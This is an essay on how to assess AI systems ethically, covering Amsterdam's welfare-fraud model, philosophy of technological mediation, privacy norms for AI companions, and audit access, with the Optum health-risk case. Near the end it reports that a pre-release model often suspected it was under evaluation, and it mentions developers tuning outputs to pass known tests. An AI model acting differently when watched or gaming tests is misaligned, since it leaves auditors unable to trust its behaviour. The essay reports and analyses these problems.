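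The pilot does not prove that nobody can build a fair model, because it was short and its manager wanted another year to improve the model. The builders also tested the caseworkers for bias and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. An outside assessment of the model would not have produced this finding. Loek Berkers, who worked on the model, finds it uncomfortable that the city then went back to those caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than the humans it would replace, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

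Some critics wanted to end the project rather than improve the model. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council could apply this rough form of the proportionality test without inspecting the model. The city had also cut the number of variables and dropped age in response to the council's earlier comments, which counts against the idea that outsiders achieve little unless they can build systems.

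Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to both the method and the purpose. He argued that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing this might still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. More fundamentally, he doubted that a city has the right to use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Much of the engineering might have been similar, but a person flagged by mistake would have received an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

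The council's distrust does not seem unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which people who do not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions. Offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. None of the four measures in the table would have dealt with this, because none of them records whether people accept being scrutinised at all.

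### Who sets the commitments and who builds them

Ratti proposes that assessors set the commitments and builders implement them, which seems the natural lesson. Ratti thinks the assessors' guidance should cover a system's structure as well as its function, because its outputs partly reflect how builders made it. The philosophers Fazelpour and Danks complain that builders often adopt ready-made measures of fairness without asking what moral ideas lie behind them. Ratti replies that arguing for those ideas is the assessors' task, so it is unfair to blame builders for not doing it.

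In Amsterdam, nobody clearly had that task. Council member Elisabeth IJmker learned of Smart Check after years of work on it, in the month officials had planned to start the pilot. She felt that the city was informing the elected council rather than asking it to decide. In her view, questions such as what counts as bias are political and ethical, and a checkbox cannot settle them. Under Ratti's scheme, someone with the authority to answer them should have done so before the builders chose a measure.

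But the assessors would have needed to stay involved after issuing their instructions. People discovered the conflict between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's only by doing the calculations, and the growing gap for parents in Amsterdam appeared only after the builders had reweighted the data for another purpose. Each discovery raised a moral question that the instruction "do not discriminate" had not settled. The division of labour can work only if builders can take such questions back to the assessors as readily as they receive instructions from them. Ratti mentions the "embedded ethics" courses that began at Harvard, in which computer science students encounter moral problems while learning to write algorithms. These courses might at least teach builders to recognise a moral choice when they face one.

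A harder problem is that much of this work takes place inside companies. Amsterdam opened its model to journalists, and an official had to defend the project before elected councillors. A private lender's engineers, by contrast, usually answer to managers, who answer to shareholders. Mittelstadt points out that consulting the people affected, employing an ethicist and settling disputes about what fairness means all cost money, and that firms may drop ethical considerations that conflict with commercial ones. Researchers have mostly studied design for values in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

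Ratti would have ethicists in companies persuade their colleagues, but persuasion is a weak safeguard when an engineer at the bank has to talk a manager into giving up €196,000. The manager can accept the commitment not to discriminate and still choose whichever respectable measure the existing scorer already passes.

Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, as states license doctors, and examining business models as well as individual conduct. A licence would give the engineer a professional reason to refuse improper work and something to lose if she went along with it, but it would not let her decide which model the bank uses. Mittelstadt also warns against this view's starting idea, that ethical problems are design flaws, because it can turn political questions into technical ones and remove them from democratic control. At the bank, people who profit from the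 answers would then settle those questions.

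## The view that there is no outside position to judge from

Outside assessors and engineers disagree about who should apply a commitment to an AI system, but both assume that the commitment existed before the system and stays the same while they apply it. Some philosophers of technology reject this assumption, arguing that the tools people live with change what they notice, what they do and eventually what they think is right. If so, the bank's scorer could gradually change the idea of fair lending that its critics use to judge it.

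According to Brey's *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* (2010), these philosophers belong to a movement that began in the 1980s and 1990s, when many in the field stopped condemning technology as a whole and began to study particular technologies. Some, including Kroes and Meijers, studied engineering and its products. Others, including Don Ihde, kept the older interest in society but looked at how people live with specific devices. Brey writes that both groups wanted to "open up the black box of technology".

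### Verbeek's argument

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek builds on Ihde's work. His *Technology design as experimental ethics* (2013) starts from the idea of mediation, which is that a technology affects how the world appears to the people using it and how they act in it. An ultrasound scan, for example, affects what an unborn child is to its parents and what their own role is. If the scan can reveal a serious disorder, they may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

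Before prenatal scans existed, no parent faced the moral decisions that these scans raise, so people do not make moral decisions independently of technology. Verbeek goes further and says that technology also mediates the frameworks people use to criticise technology. Parents who grew up with scans might come to think that a responsible couple has one, and they would then judge the next kind of prenatal test by a standard that scans helped to create.

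Verbeek thinks that no border exists between people and their technologies, so he concludes that an ethicist cannot act as a "border guard" who decides which technologies may enter human life. In his view, opposing technology as such makes as little sense as opposing gravity or language.

Verbeek denies that this means anything goes. He draws on Michel Foucault, who held that critics cannot stand outside the world they criticise but can still look for what is arbitrary in things that seem necessary. Applied to technology, this means asking where its influences come from, what they do, and whether they could be different. Verbeek says people can still reject a technology, but they should not overestimate how far they can step back from it.

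### Accompanying a technology from within

Verbeek (2010), in *Accompanying Technology*, had already proposed that ethicists should "accompany" technologies instead of assessing them. The ethicist joins the people who design, introduce and use a technology, and asks mainly how it could play a good part in their lives, rather than whether to allow it.

Verbeek's main example is a system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which reduces lung capacity. These patients must exercise enough to slow the disease without exhausting themselves. Sensors on the body record their activity and condition, and a website advises them how active to be. An ethicist acting as a border guard would ask whether the monitoring is too invasive and whether the system is safe and reliable. Verbeek also asks whether constant measurement will make patients see their whole lives in medical terms, whether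 they will take the blame when things go wrong, and what happens to care when nurses spend less time talking to patients and more time keeping the system running. Designers could prevent patients from checking their condition more than twice a day, and the rules for using the system could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

An assessor who worked only from a list of rights could easily miss these questions, but the answers still depend on familiar values. A limit of two checks a day makes sense only if it is bad for an illness to take over someone's life, and people believed that long before wearable sensors existed.

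Verbeek accepts that designers must assess a technology's influences as well as anticipate them. He insists that this assessment is a "fully-fledged part" of accompaniment and not a return to guarding borders. Designers should examine the influences they intend, the unintended ones they could have foreseen, the eventual outcomes, and the form each influence takes. To assess the form, he uses a scheme by the design researcher Nynke Tromp that sorts influences by strength and visibility. The lending examples in the table are invented.

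| Form of influence | Strength and visibility | Verbeek's example | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Strong, visible | A speed bump | An application that stops until the applicant links a bank account |
| Persuasive | Weak, visible | A beep that reminds a driver to fasten the seat belt | A message suggesting that the applicant pay off a credit card first |
| Seductive | Weak, hidden | A coffee machine in the hall, which gets colleagues talking | A default loan slightly larger than most people need |
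| Decisive | Strong, hidden | A tall building without a lift, which makes people use the stairs | A form with no place to enter irregular income |

The scheme also helps external assessors, because it draws attention to influences that don't appear in a list of approvals and refusals. For example, a freelancer who gives up at the form is never refused, so the list doesn't include their case.

Accompaniment also has a practical weakness, because an ethicist who helps shape a product becomes partly responsible for it. After two years on the bank's design team, she may find it hard to say that the bank should scrap the scorer. Verbeek wants her to speak for perspectives the team would otherwise neglect, but the team can ignore her, and her presence may reassure outsiders who would have asked harder questions. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients, not a member of the project team, told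 the city to end its fraud model.

### What checklists miss

In *Beyond checklists*, Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015) apply the same ideas to Palm and Hansson's 2006 method for assessing the ethics of new technologies and find three faults in it.

An assessment that looks only for harm misses ways in which a technology might improve moral life. One example is telecare, in which nurses monitor and advise patients at a distance. Because the nurses cannot see their patients, they cannot judge them hastily by appearance, and Oudshoorn's research suggests that this protects patients from discrimination.

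Its list of ethical issues is also fixed in advance, so it cannot account for how a technology changes the principles on the list. It treats different technologies, and different users, as more alike than they are. In Oudshoorn's research, some heart patients would not use a mobile monitor at work or on public transport, because everyone around them would have known from its beeps that they were ill. Some elderly patients could not hear such beeps.

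The complaints about harm and about differences between users are fair criticisms of a bad checklist, but not of external standards. The absence of visual cues is a benefit only because discrimination is wrong, which is an old commitment. The beeping monitor raises an ordinary problem of privacy. In both cases the assessor lacked knowledge of how nurses and patients behave, which she could get by watching and asking them. The test of proportionality described earlier already covers a measure's benefits as well as its burdens, and it applies to one measure in one setting.

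The complaint that principles themselves change is more serious, because better observation would not answer it.

### Soft impacts and moral change

Kiran and colleagues call a technology's effects on identities, relationships, norms and values its "soft impacts". They contrast these with "hard impacts", such as pollution, unemployment and health risks, which are easier to quantify. Soft impacts are not necessarily mild or easy to reverse. Developers often dismiss them as irrelevant or as a private matter for users.

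Some effects appear quickly within one profession. Telecare required a new occupation, the telenurse, and required doctors to hand over some of their responsibility to telecare centres. Some doctors refused to use the equipment for that reason, although they had no complaints about how well it worked.

Other soft impacts spread slowly through a whole society. Most people follow the norm against shoplifting out of routine and hardly notice it. A new technology can make people notice such a routine and argue about it, or it can wear the routine away without any argument. Kiran and colleagues cite the view that the washing machine and the contraceptive pill helped to change the social roles of men and women. The philosopher Annemarie Mol has argued that the pill, by separating sex from having children, also contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. In this sense technology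 and morality influence each other as they develop, and philosophical debate usually plays a small part.

Danaher and Sætra, who elsewhere argued against a separate ethics for each technology, list ways that technology can change morality in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023). A technology can add options, make decisions easier or harder, create new kinds of relationship, alter what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift power between them, and change how they perceive a situation. For example, a credit-scoring system that makes lending decisions almost effortless might lead customers to expect an answer within minutes and to see a week of careful thought as poor service.

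Van de Poel and Kudina, in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), explain why changes in values brought about by technology are sometimes reasonable. They treat values as tools for recognising and solving moral problems. When a technology creates a problem that existing values handle badly, people may apply an old value in a new way, change what it means, or develop a new one. On this account, a change in values can succeed or fail, depending on whether it helps people deal with the problem. This gives critics a basis for judging the change, which a history of changing attitudes alone would not provide.

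The evidence for soft impacts comes mostly from looking back. The pill arrived alongside feminism, wider education and changes in the law, and nobody can say precisely how much of the moral change it caused. Kiran and colleagues admit there is no established method for predicting the soft impacts of a particular technology. Their work therefore gives a company deciding whether to release a product next month scenarios rather than forecasts.

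### Practices and the people in them

Ratti's third kind of inquiry, the ethics of AI, studies soft impacts in one setting at a time. Ratti takes the idea of a communal practice from the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that each practice has goods of its own, which people achieve by trying to meet its standards. A chess player who cheats can win prize money but cannot get the satisfaction of a well-played game. People in a practice also share views about which means are legitimate. Ratti argues that anything that changes a practice affects people's chances of living a good life, because they pursue many of their main ambitions through practices.

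These effects depend on the setting as well as the system, so nobody can work them out from the system alone. Ratti's example is a recommender system, the software that chooses what people see online. It may cut some users off from other ideas of how to live, but someone who meets different ideas at work or among friends will be much less affected than someone who spends most of the day online, even though the system has the same structure and performs the same task for both.

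Two banks could likewise install the same mortgage scorer for the same purpose. In one, experienced loan officers interview applicants, then look at the score and overrule it when they have good reason. In the other, managers reward speed, and after ten years no one on staff can judge an application without the score. An assessor who knew only what the scorer does and how it was built could not tell these banks apart.

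This limits external assessment, but it does not support the claim that there is no outside position. Ratti's ethicists need more facts than an external assessor does, but they still need a standard to judge whether a system might shape a practice negatively. They take that standard from a framework in moral philosophy, political theory or the social sciences.

Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, make a related argument about medicine. They want AI ethics to pay attention to the life-world, by which they mean the practices that shape how people are born, raise children, fall ill, care for each other and die. A decision that is morally and legally correct may still not be good for the people who live with it. Suppose software recommends the treatment that gives an old farmer the best chance of survival, but the treatment would keep him in a distant hospital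 for most of the time he has left. The software follows statistics, the doctor applies a general rule to a case, and the farmer has to find a way to continue his life. Heuser and colleagues think good decisions combine all three ways of reasoning, which takes judgement because no principle contains the rules for its own application.

They offer this as a supplement to principles, and they say that protecting people from discrimination and rights violations also requires political action. That is wise, because established ways of life can be unjust. If the daughters in a family have always given up their jobs to nurse their parents, someone needs a principle of equality to object. *Ethics as attention to context* (2021) likewise argues that AI ethics should turn from abstract principles to practical contexts and relations, because abstraction may hide social, political and environmental damage.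 People also recognise that kind of damage by comparing it with what they already value.

### Why a standard's history does not disqualify it

According to Kiran and colleagues, the criteria for judging a technology are "not independent of what they are supposed to assess". This could mean that technology in general has influenced moral standards, which is almost certainly true, or that the particular system under assessment has influenced them, which is usually false when the system is new. For example, the imaginary bank's scorer had no influence on the racial equality directive that the European Union passed in 2000. An external assessor only needs standards that are independent of the system being assessed. Ratti's definition requires commitments to be external to AI systems, not free of all technological influence.

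A standard's technological history can make it more useful. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, partly because newspapers could now print photographs of people without their consent. Cameras helped produce this standard, and people have judged cameras by it ever since. Similarly, a surveyor can measure a factory with a tape the factory made, as long as the tape is accurate. Whether a standard is sound depends on the reasons for it, and how people came to hold it does not settle that.

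Verbeek's argument is stronger for technologies that people have lived with for a long time. If banks used scores for thirty years, customers might come to think that "creditworthy" means having a high score, and they could no longer use the word to criticise the scores. This gives assessors a reason to start early. But early on they know little about a technology's effects, and by the time they know more, it may be too entrenched to change. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, respond to it by studying online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, in which people were already working out new meanings of privacy. The study supports what they call a modest form of anticipation, which can show assessors how a value is changing but not whether it should.

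Accompaniment needs an answer to that question as well, since Verbeek wants to help shape "good hybrids" of people and technology and avoid undesirable ones. Scholars who work with the mediation approach have also raised doubts. In *Can the Technological Mediation Approach Improve TA Practice?*, Kudina and de Boer (2019) describe the approach's target as an "external yardstick procedure". An earlier article by de Boer, Hoek and Kudina, *Can the technological mediation approach improve technology assessment?*, questions the approach's ambition to complement ordinary assessment. Kiran and colleagues themselves let existing ethical theories inform an evaluation, so in practice they use the yardstick too, though they expect to revise it.

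It is sensible to hold moral standards loosely because they change, but the fact that they change can also be a reason to hold on to them more tightly. If people grow used to surveillance by living under it, a standard that follows their attitudes will eventually approve of it, however much harm it does. Societies put some rights in constitutions that are hard to amend because they expect to be tempted to give those rights up. But people also hold on to bad standards. Someone who had clung to the sexual morality of 1950 would have treated the changes that followed the pill as pure loss. An assessor therefore needs a way to favour existing commitments without making them permanent.

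### Norms that belong to a setting

Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that people who treat AI as new moral ground overlook the norms that already govern the places where they use it. The computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn mocked an earlier version of this habit in 1991 by remarking that robbing someone with a scalpel does not make the robbery a problem of medical ethics.

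The proposal extends contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She rejects a simple division between public and private information and argues that each social context has norms about who may pass what kind of information to whom, and on what terms. A doctor who learns of a patient's drinking problem, for example, may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. A technology that breaks such a norm is presumed to violate contextual integrity. Its defenders can overturn that presumption by showing that the new practice serves the purposes of the context better than the old norm did. Until then, the old norm stands, because it probably reflects experience that newcomers lack.

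Mussgnug applies this reasoning to all professional standards. Economists who measure poverty, for example, have learned to test their measures and explain the choices behind them. Developers who estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data often do neither, and researchers have found that such estimates can miss short-term changes and understate extreme poverty. Aid might then go to the wrong places, and the communities that lose out may be unable to challenge an estimate that nobody can explain to them.

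These norms come from existing practices rather than from the technology being assessed. An assessor who uses them asks what doctors, lenders or teachers already expect of each other, and why. This answers much of the criticism in this debate, because she doesn't need a viewpoint outside history or a universal list of norms to apply to every case.

Mussgnug anticipates the charge of conservatism and replies that the approach requires initial respect for existing norms, not obedience to them. Many of these norms reflect racism, sexism or colonialism, and AI may offer a good occasion to change them, but people should first say what is wrong with the old norm. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on those who want change, but this could work badly for the people the old norms hurt, who often have the least power to get a hearing. A loan officers' tradition of trusting "people we know" is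 also a contextual norm, and the commitment against discrimination has to override it. Contextual norms therefore add to fundamental rights and cannot replace them.

The approach also needs a context with settled norms. Mussgnug says developers of general-purpose systems must respect the norms of every context where people use those systems, which is harder when one conversation belongs to several contexts.

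### Privacy and the AI companion

In a hypothetical case, a woman talks to an AI companion every evening, mostly about her marriage, and the company that runs it uses the conversations to select advertisements for her. The companion is partly like a friend, a therapist and a diary, so it is unclear which norms apply. A friend may not sell what she hears, a therapist certainly may not, and nobody expects a diary to have other readers. The company has therefore broken the norms of all three contexts, and the assessor does not have to choose between them.

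Similar things have happened. Mussgnug cites a 2022 report in which the Mozilla Foundation found that mental health apps shared sensitive data widely. The foundation called the business a "data harvesting bonanza". Crisis Text Line, a non-profit service for people in distress, drew criticism for sharing users' data with a company it had created to sell customer service software.

If the woman says that she plans to kill herself, the three contexts lead to different responses. A therapist may break confidence under professional rules, a friend might telephone her sister, and a diary does nothing. People will have to develop a norm for companions in this situation, and they can use the older norms only to help decide what it should take into account.

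Suppose that 70 per cent of users object to the advertising in the first year and only 30 per cent in the sixth. The survey figures cannot show whether users had good moral reasons to stop objecting or had just grown used to the advertising, though other evidence could help. A philosopher writing for the Prindle Institute raised the same problem about camera glasses. She expected Spectacles, a later pair, to cause less concern than Google Glass, but left open whether this would be for good moral reasons or because people had grown more comfortable with being monitored.

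| What researchers could find out | If the commitment has improved | If it has eroded |
|---|---|---|
| How users react when they learn exactly who uses their conversations, and for what | Few object | Objections return to about 70 per cent |
| What users choose when an equally good version without advertising costs the same | Most see no reason to switch | Most switch |
| What users tell the companion | They speak freely and seek help sooner | They avoid subjects that could embarrass them |
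| What happens when information leaks | Harm is rare, and victims get redress | People lose jobs or relationships and have no remedy |
| What the husband and others she talks about think | They accept the practice once they understand it | They object, but nobody asks them |

The findings about users' reactions and choices show whether people really accept a looser norm or are merely unaware of it or resigned to it. Acceptance alone does not make the norm an improvement, because people can sincerely accept a bad bargain. The findings about frankness and harm matter more, because the purpose of confidentiality is to let people speak openly about their troubles without suffering for it. A looser norm could be an improvement if it served this purpose as well as the old one and also gave people something valuable. Nissenbaum's test and van de Poel and Kudina's account of values lead to much the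 same question here.

The husband belongs in the table because changes in norms also affect people who never chose the technology. Kiran and colleagues note that mobile phones and social media created an expectation that everyone is always available, and that friends and employers put pressure on people who resist it. An assessor who surveyed only the companion's users would leave out the people with most reason to complain.

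A critic could reply that the purpose of confidentiality might also change. People who had confided in machines since childhood might no longer value having secrets, so evidence about whether the companion protects their secrets would not sway these people. The assessor could still ask what they had given up and whether they knew it, but she would then be arguing about what makes a good life, which no experiment would settle.

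AI could also make people's standards of privacy more demanding. A human friend cannot forget a confession on request, and nobody expects her to. Users of AI companions, however, might come to demand that a company delete a conversation completely as soon as they ask.

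## Can behaviour alone show that a commitment has been broken?

A single output can prove that a commitment has been broken, but a breach can't be ruled out just because many outputs are good. Suppose the company behind an AI companion promises to delete any conversation as soon as a user asks. If the companion refers to a deleted conversation a week later, the user knows that the company has broken its promise, even though she can't see its servers. If the companion never refers to it, she has much weaker evidence that the promise was kept. The company may have deleted the conversation, but it may also have kept a copy for its advertisers, or one that the companion would draw on if she asked the right question.

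Discrimination is harder to establish because a single refusal seldom shows it. Establishing it in the invented loan case required 2,000 decisions and a record of each applicant's ethnic group, but no knowledge of how the scorer worked. What else an outsider can learn depends on what the bank lets her see.

### Levels of access

An audit is a structured check of how well a system meets stated requirements. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access an auditor may have.

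| Access | What the auditor can do | With the mortgage scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and observe outputs | Submit invented applications and read the risk classes |
| Grey-box | See some internal information as well | See how close each application came to a different class |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the internals without being able to copy them | Study the network on the bank's own servers |
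| White-box | See everything inside the system, copy it and train it further | Take the network away and experiment on it |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Read the past loan records and the builders' rules for missing entries |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other four kinds, because an auditor may have every document about a system without being able to run it, or may be free to run it without seeing any documents.

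External assessment requires more than black-box access. The assessor has to know what a system is for, and she can't learn that from queries, because the same risk classes can serve different goals. Casper and colleagues count details of deployment as outside-the-box information, so even an assessor with no interest in the network has to read something the bank wrote.

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had little beyond black-box access and short summary documents. Some companies preferred to give only limited access. Casper and colleagues quote Google's 2021 lobbying of the European Union over the draft AI Act, in which it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

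### Five limits and five replies

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does such audits, answered them one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She agrees that three of them describe black-box audits accurately, but she rejects all five as criticisms.

Their first complaint is that black-box auditors can't reach a general understanding of a system. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors use rules of thumb to choose which ones matter, and they miss failures caused by inputs that ordinary tests don't include. O'Neil replies that she instead collects all the historical data she can get from the company or through a regulator, and looks at how the system treated actual people. She calls understanding a "misleading and unattainable goal", because even the programmers don't really understand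 the system.

O'Neil's method suits the bank well, because the commitment not to discriminate is about real applicants, not imaginary ones. But it comes as late as other outside verdicts, since records exist only once a system is in use. O'Neil also means something different by "black box" than Casper and colleagues do. They have in mind an auditor who sends queries to a system, while she uses the organisation's own records of whom it assessed and what it decided. Most people who can query a system will never see those records.

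Black-box auditors also can't study a system's parts separately. If the bank rejects everyone below a certain income before the network scores them, an auditor who sees only final decisions can't tell whether the income rule or the network causes the gap. O'Neil agrees but doesn't consider this a flaw, because audits "are not supposed to identify where things go wrong", only to decide whether something is going wrong. Her view is right for a refused family, who lost the house whichever part was responsible. The limit matters more to a second bank that is thinking of buying the network without the income rule, because an audit of the two together doesn't show what the network would do alone.

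Casper and colleagues also warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just the cases they cover. O'Neil answers that an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on a battery of tests. Historical records make cheating harder because a bank can't change which loans it refused, although it could hand over incomplete data.

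That answer depends largely on the word "consistently". Suppose the scorer marks down anyone who has moved house in the past year. This year people in both ethnic groups moved equally often, so the scorer passes every test. Next year the city demolishes an estate where mostly one group lives, and hundreds of the displaced families apply. The same rule now produces a large gap between the groups. Someone who knew the rule could have predicted this, while O'Neil would find it in next year's records. A reply in the comments under her post acknowledges that systems need constant monitoring even when people think they understand them.

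The two sides nearly agree about explanations. According to Casper and colleagues, black-box methods of explaining a decision often fail to identify the inputs that caused it, and language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need better access, whereas O'Neil concludes that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm. Her position resembles Krishnan's argument against treating interpretability as a goal in itself, and it is sound as long as nobody is legally entitled to the explanation.

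Finally, black-box audits give little help with repairs. They mainly let developers retrain a system on the failures that auditors found, which can leave the cause untouched. O'Neil says that repairs are an engineer's job, and that anyone paid both to audit and to repair a system would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. This is a good argument against paying auditors to make repairs, but it doesn't show that they should have less access to the system. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who see confidential records under rules that keep them independent.

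Most of these exchanges reflect different views of what an audit is for. O'Neil wants to decide whether something is wrong, while Casper and colleagues also want to know why, and whether it will happen again. A court deciding whether the bank discriminated last year often doesn't need to know the cause. But a regulator deciding whether to let a hundred banks buy the scorer needs to predict how it will behave, and past decisions support that prediction only if the future resembles the past.

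Even then the support is weaker than it looks. Suppose an auditor runs *n* tests, drawn at random from a system's real use, and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual statistical standard, the auditor can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Setting

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. For a bank with 2,000 applicants a year, that is about six people. For a companion that holds a million conversations a day, it is about 3,000 conversations daily. Rare failures can therefore survive a large and honest test, and the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

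### The health-risk algorithm

O'Neil's example of a proper finding concerns how an algorithm from the company Optum treated Black patients. Ratti and Graves discuss the same health-risk algorithm, and the original study is detailed enough to test both sides. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a tool that scores patients so that hospitals can offer the neediest ones extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

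The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who had a particular type of insurance contract. They matched each risk score with the patient's diagnoses, test results and costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the extra care if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

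Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure need equally well for everyone. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and their blood tests showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see what this meant for access to care. They replaced the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures describe the makeup of the selected group, although the abstract's phrase "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" could be read to mean that nearly half of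 all Black patients would get help. The result is also an ideal case, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

All of this came from scores, medical records and the patients' own statements of their race. The researchers had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished. O'Neil is therefore right that auditors can establish a serious wrong without the developer's help, if a customer such as a hospital shares its records.

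But the result depended on which outcome was compared with the scores. An auditor who had used the next year's spending would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were similar at every other level too. Obermeyer and colleagues used health as their main measure because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. Knowing the goal was therefore more useful at this stage than knowing the network, which is a strong argument for external assessment.

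The explanation was the training target, the quantity that developers train a model to predict, which here was spending rather than illness. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the paper points to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to how doctors treat Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost was bound to underrate Black patients' illness, even though the developers had left race out of the inputs.

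An outsider might have guessed this from the results, since the scores matched spending in both groups but did not match illness in either. The results alone could not have confirmed the guess, because other causes, such as thinner medical records for Black patients, could also make a score underrate their illness. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many causal explanations can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. Obermeyer and colleagues did not have to guess, because they knew what the algorithm was trained to predict.

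They then trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
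| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the first model. The best result is far below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, much of which depended on already knowing the patients' health.

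The maker repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined illness with cost, changing nothing else, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. Doctors who saw the original scores had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random.

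Casper and colleagues are therefore right that a finding of harm leaves out things that matter. Knowing the cause showed how to repair the algorithm cheaply and where else to look for the fault. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost, so the same fault was probably common across the industry, which nobody could have learned by studying one hospital's patients.

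But the case supports only part of what Casper and colleagues ask for. The training target is a fact about how the makers built the algorithm, and they could have documented it in one sentence. The researchers didn't need to trace how the model turned insurance claims into scores, so outside-the-box access was enough and white-box access would have added little.

### Language models in tests and in use

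The hospital had three years of records on one task. A language model may perform thousands of tasks, and its developer may replace it within months, so auditors often have no comparable records and must write tests instead.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how Eticas, an auditing firm, turns test results into a verdict. Eticas measures how often a system fails, converts the rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and gives a grade from A to E based on the worst severity found. The worked example uses published results on how often a GPT-4 model from 2023 revealed an email address that someone else had entered. The model did so in none of the trials under the easiest conditions, in 51 per cent under harder ones and in 84 per cent under the hardest, so Eticas gives it an E.

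An auditor who had run only the easiest test would have reported no problem, and one who averaged the three would have reported 45 per cent. The firm instead reports its worst finding, because clients and regulators ask "what is the worst thing you found and how bad is it". This is a sensible rule for confidentiality, where a single leak may already be a breach. The example also shows that a verdict based on behaviour depends heavily on the auditor thinking of the right tests, which was the opening complaint of Casper and colleagues.

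The firm's scale also implicitly relies on information about structure. If a model reveals something that a user typed in, Eticas assigns the highest severity at rates of 60 per cent or more. If the model reproduces personal data from its training, the threshold is 30 per cent, because the people concerned may not know that the model was exposed to their data. A leaked address looks the same on the screen in both cases, so someone has to know or find out that it was in the training data before applying the stricter threshold.

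Behaviour in tests may also fail to represent behaviour in use, because the output of recent models often includes suspicions that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment evaluation. This undermines the assumption, needed for the 3/*n* calculation, that the system behaves in the tests as it does elsewhere. It also strengthens O'Neil's preference for records of real use, but for a companion those records are the private conversations that the audit is supposed to protect.

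Even in a realistic test, a system may give a good answer on a bad basis. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if those outputs are also based on the considerations that matter morally. Haas and colleagues argue that current tests measure performance and that people who speak of AI's "moral expertise" assume competence.

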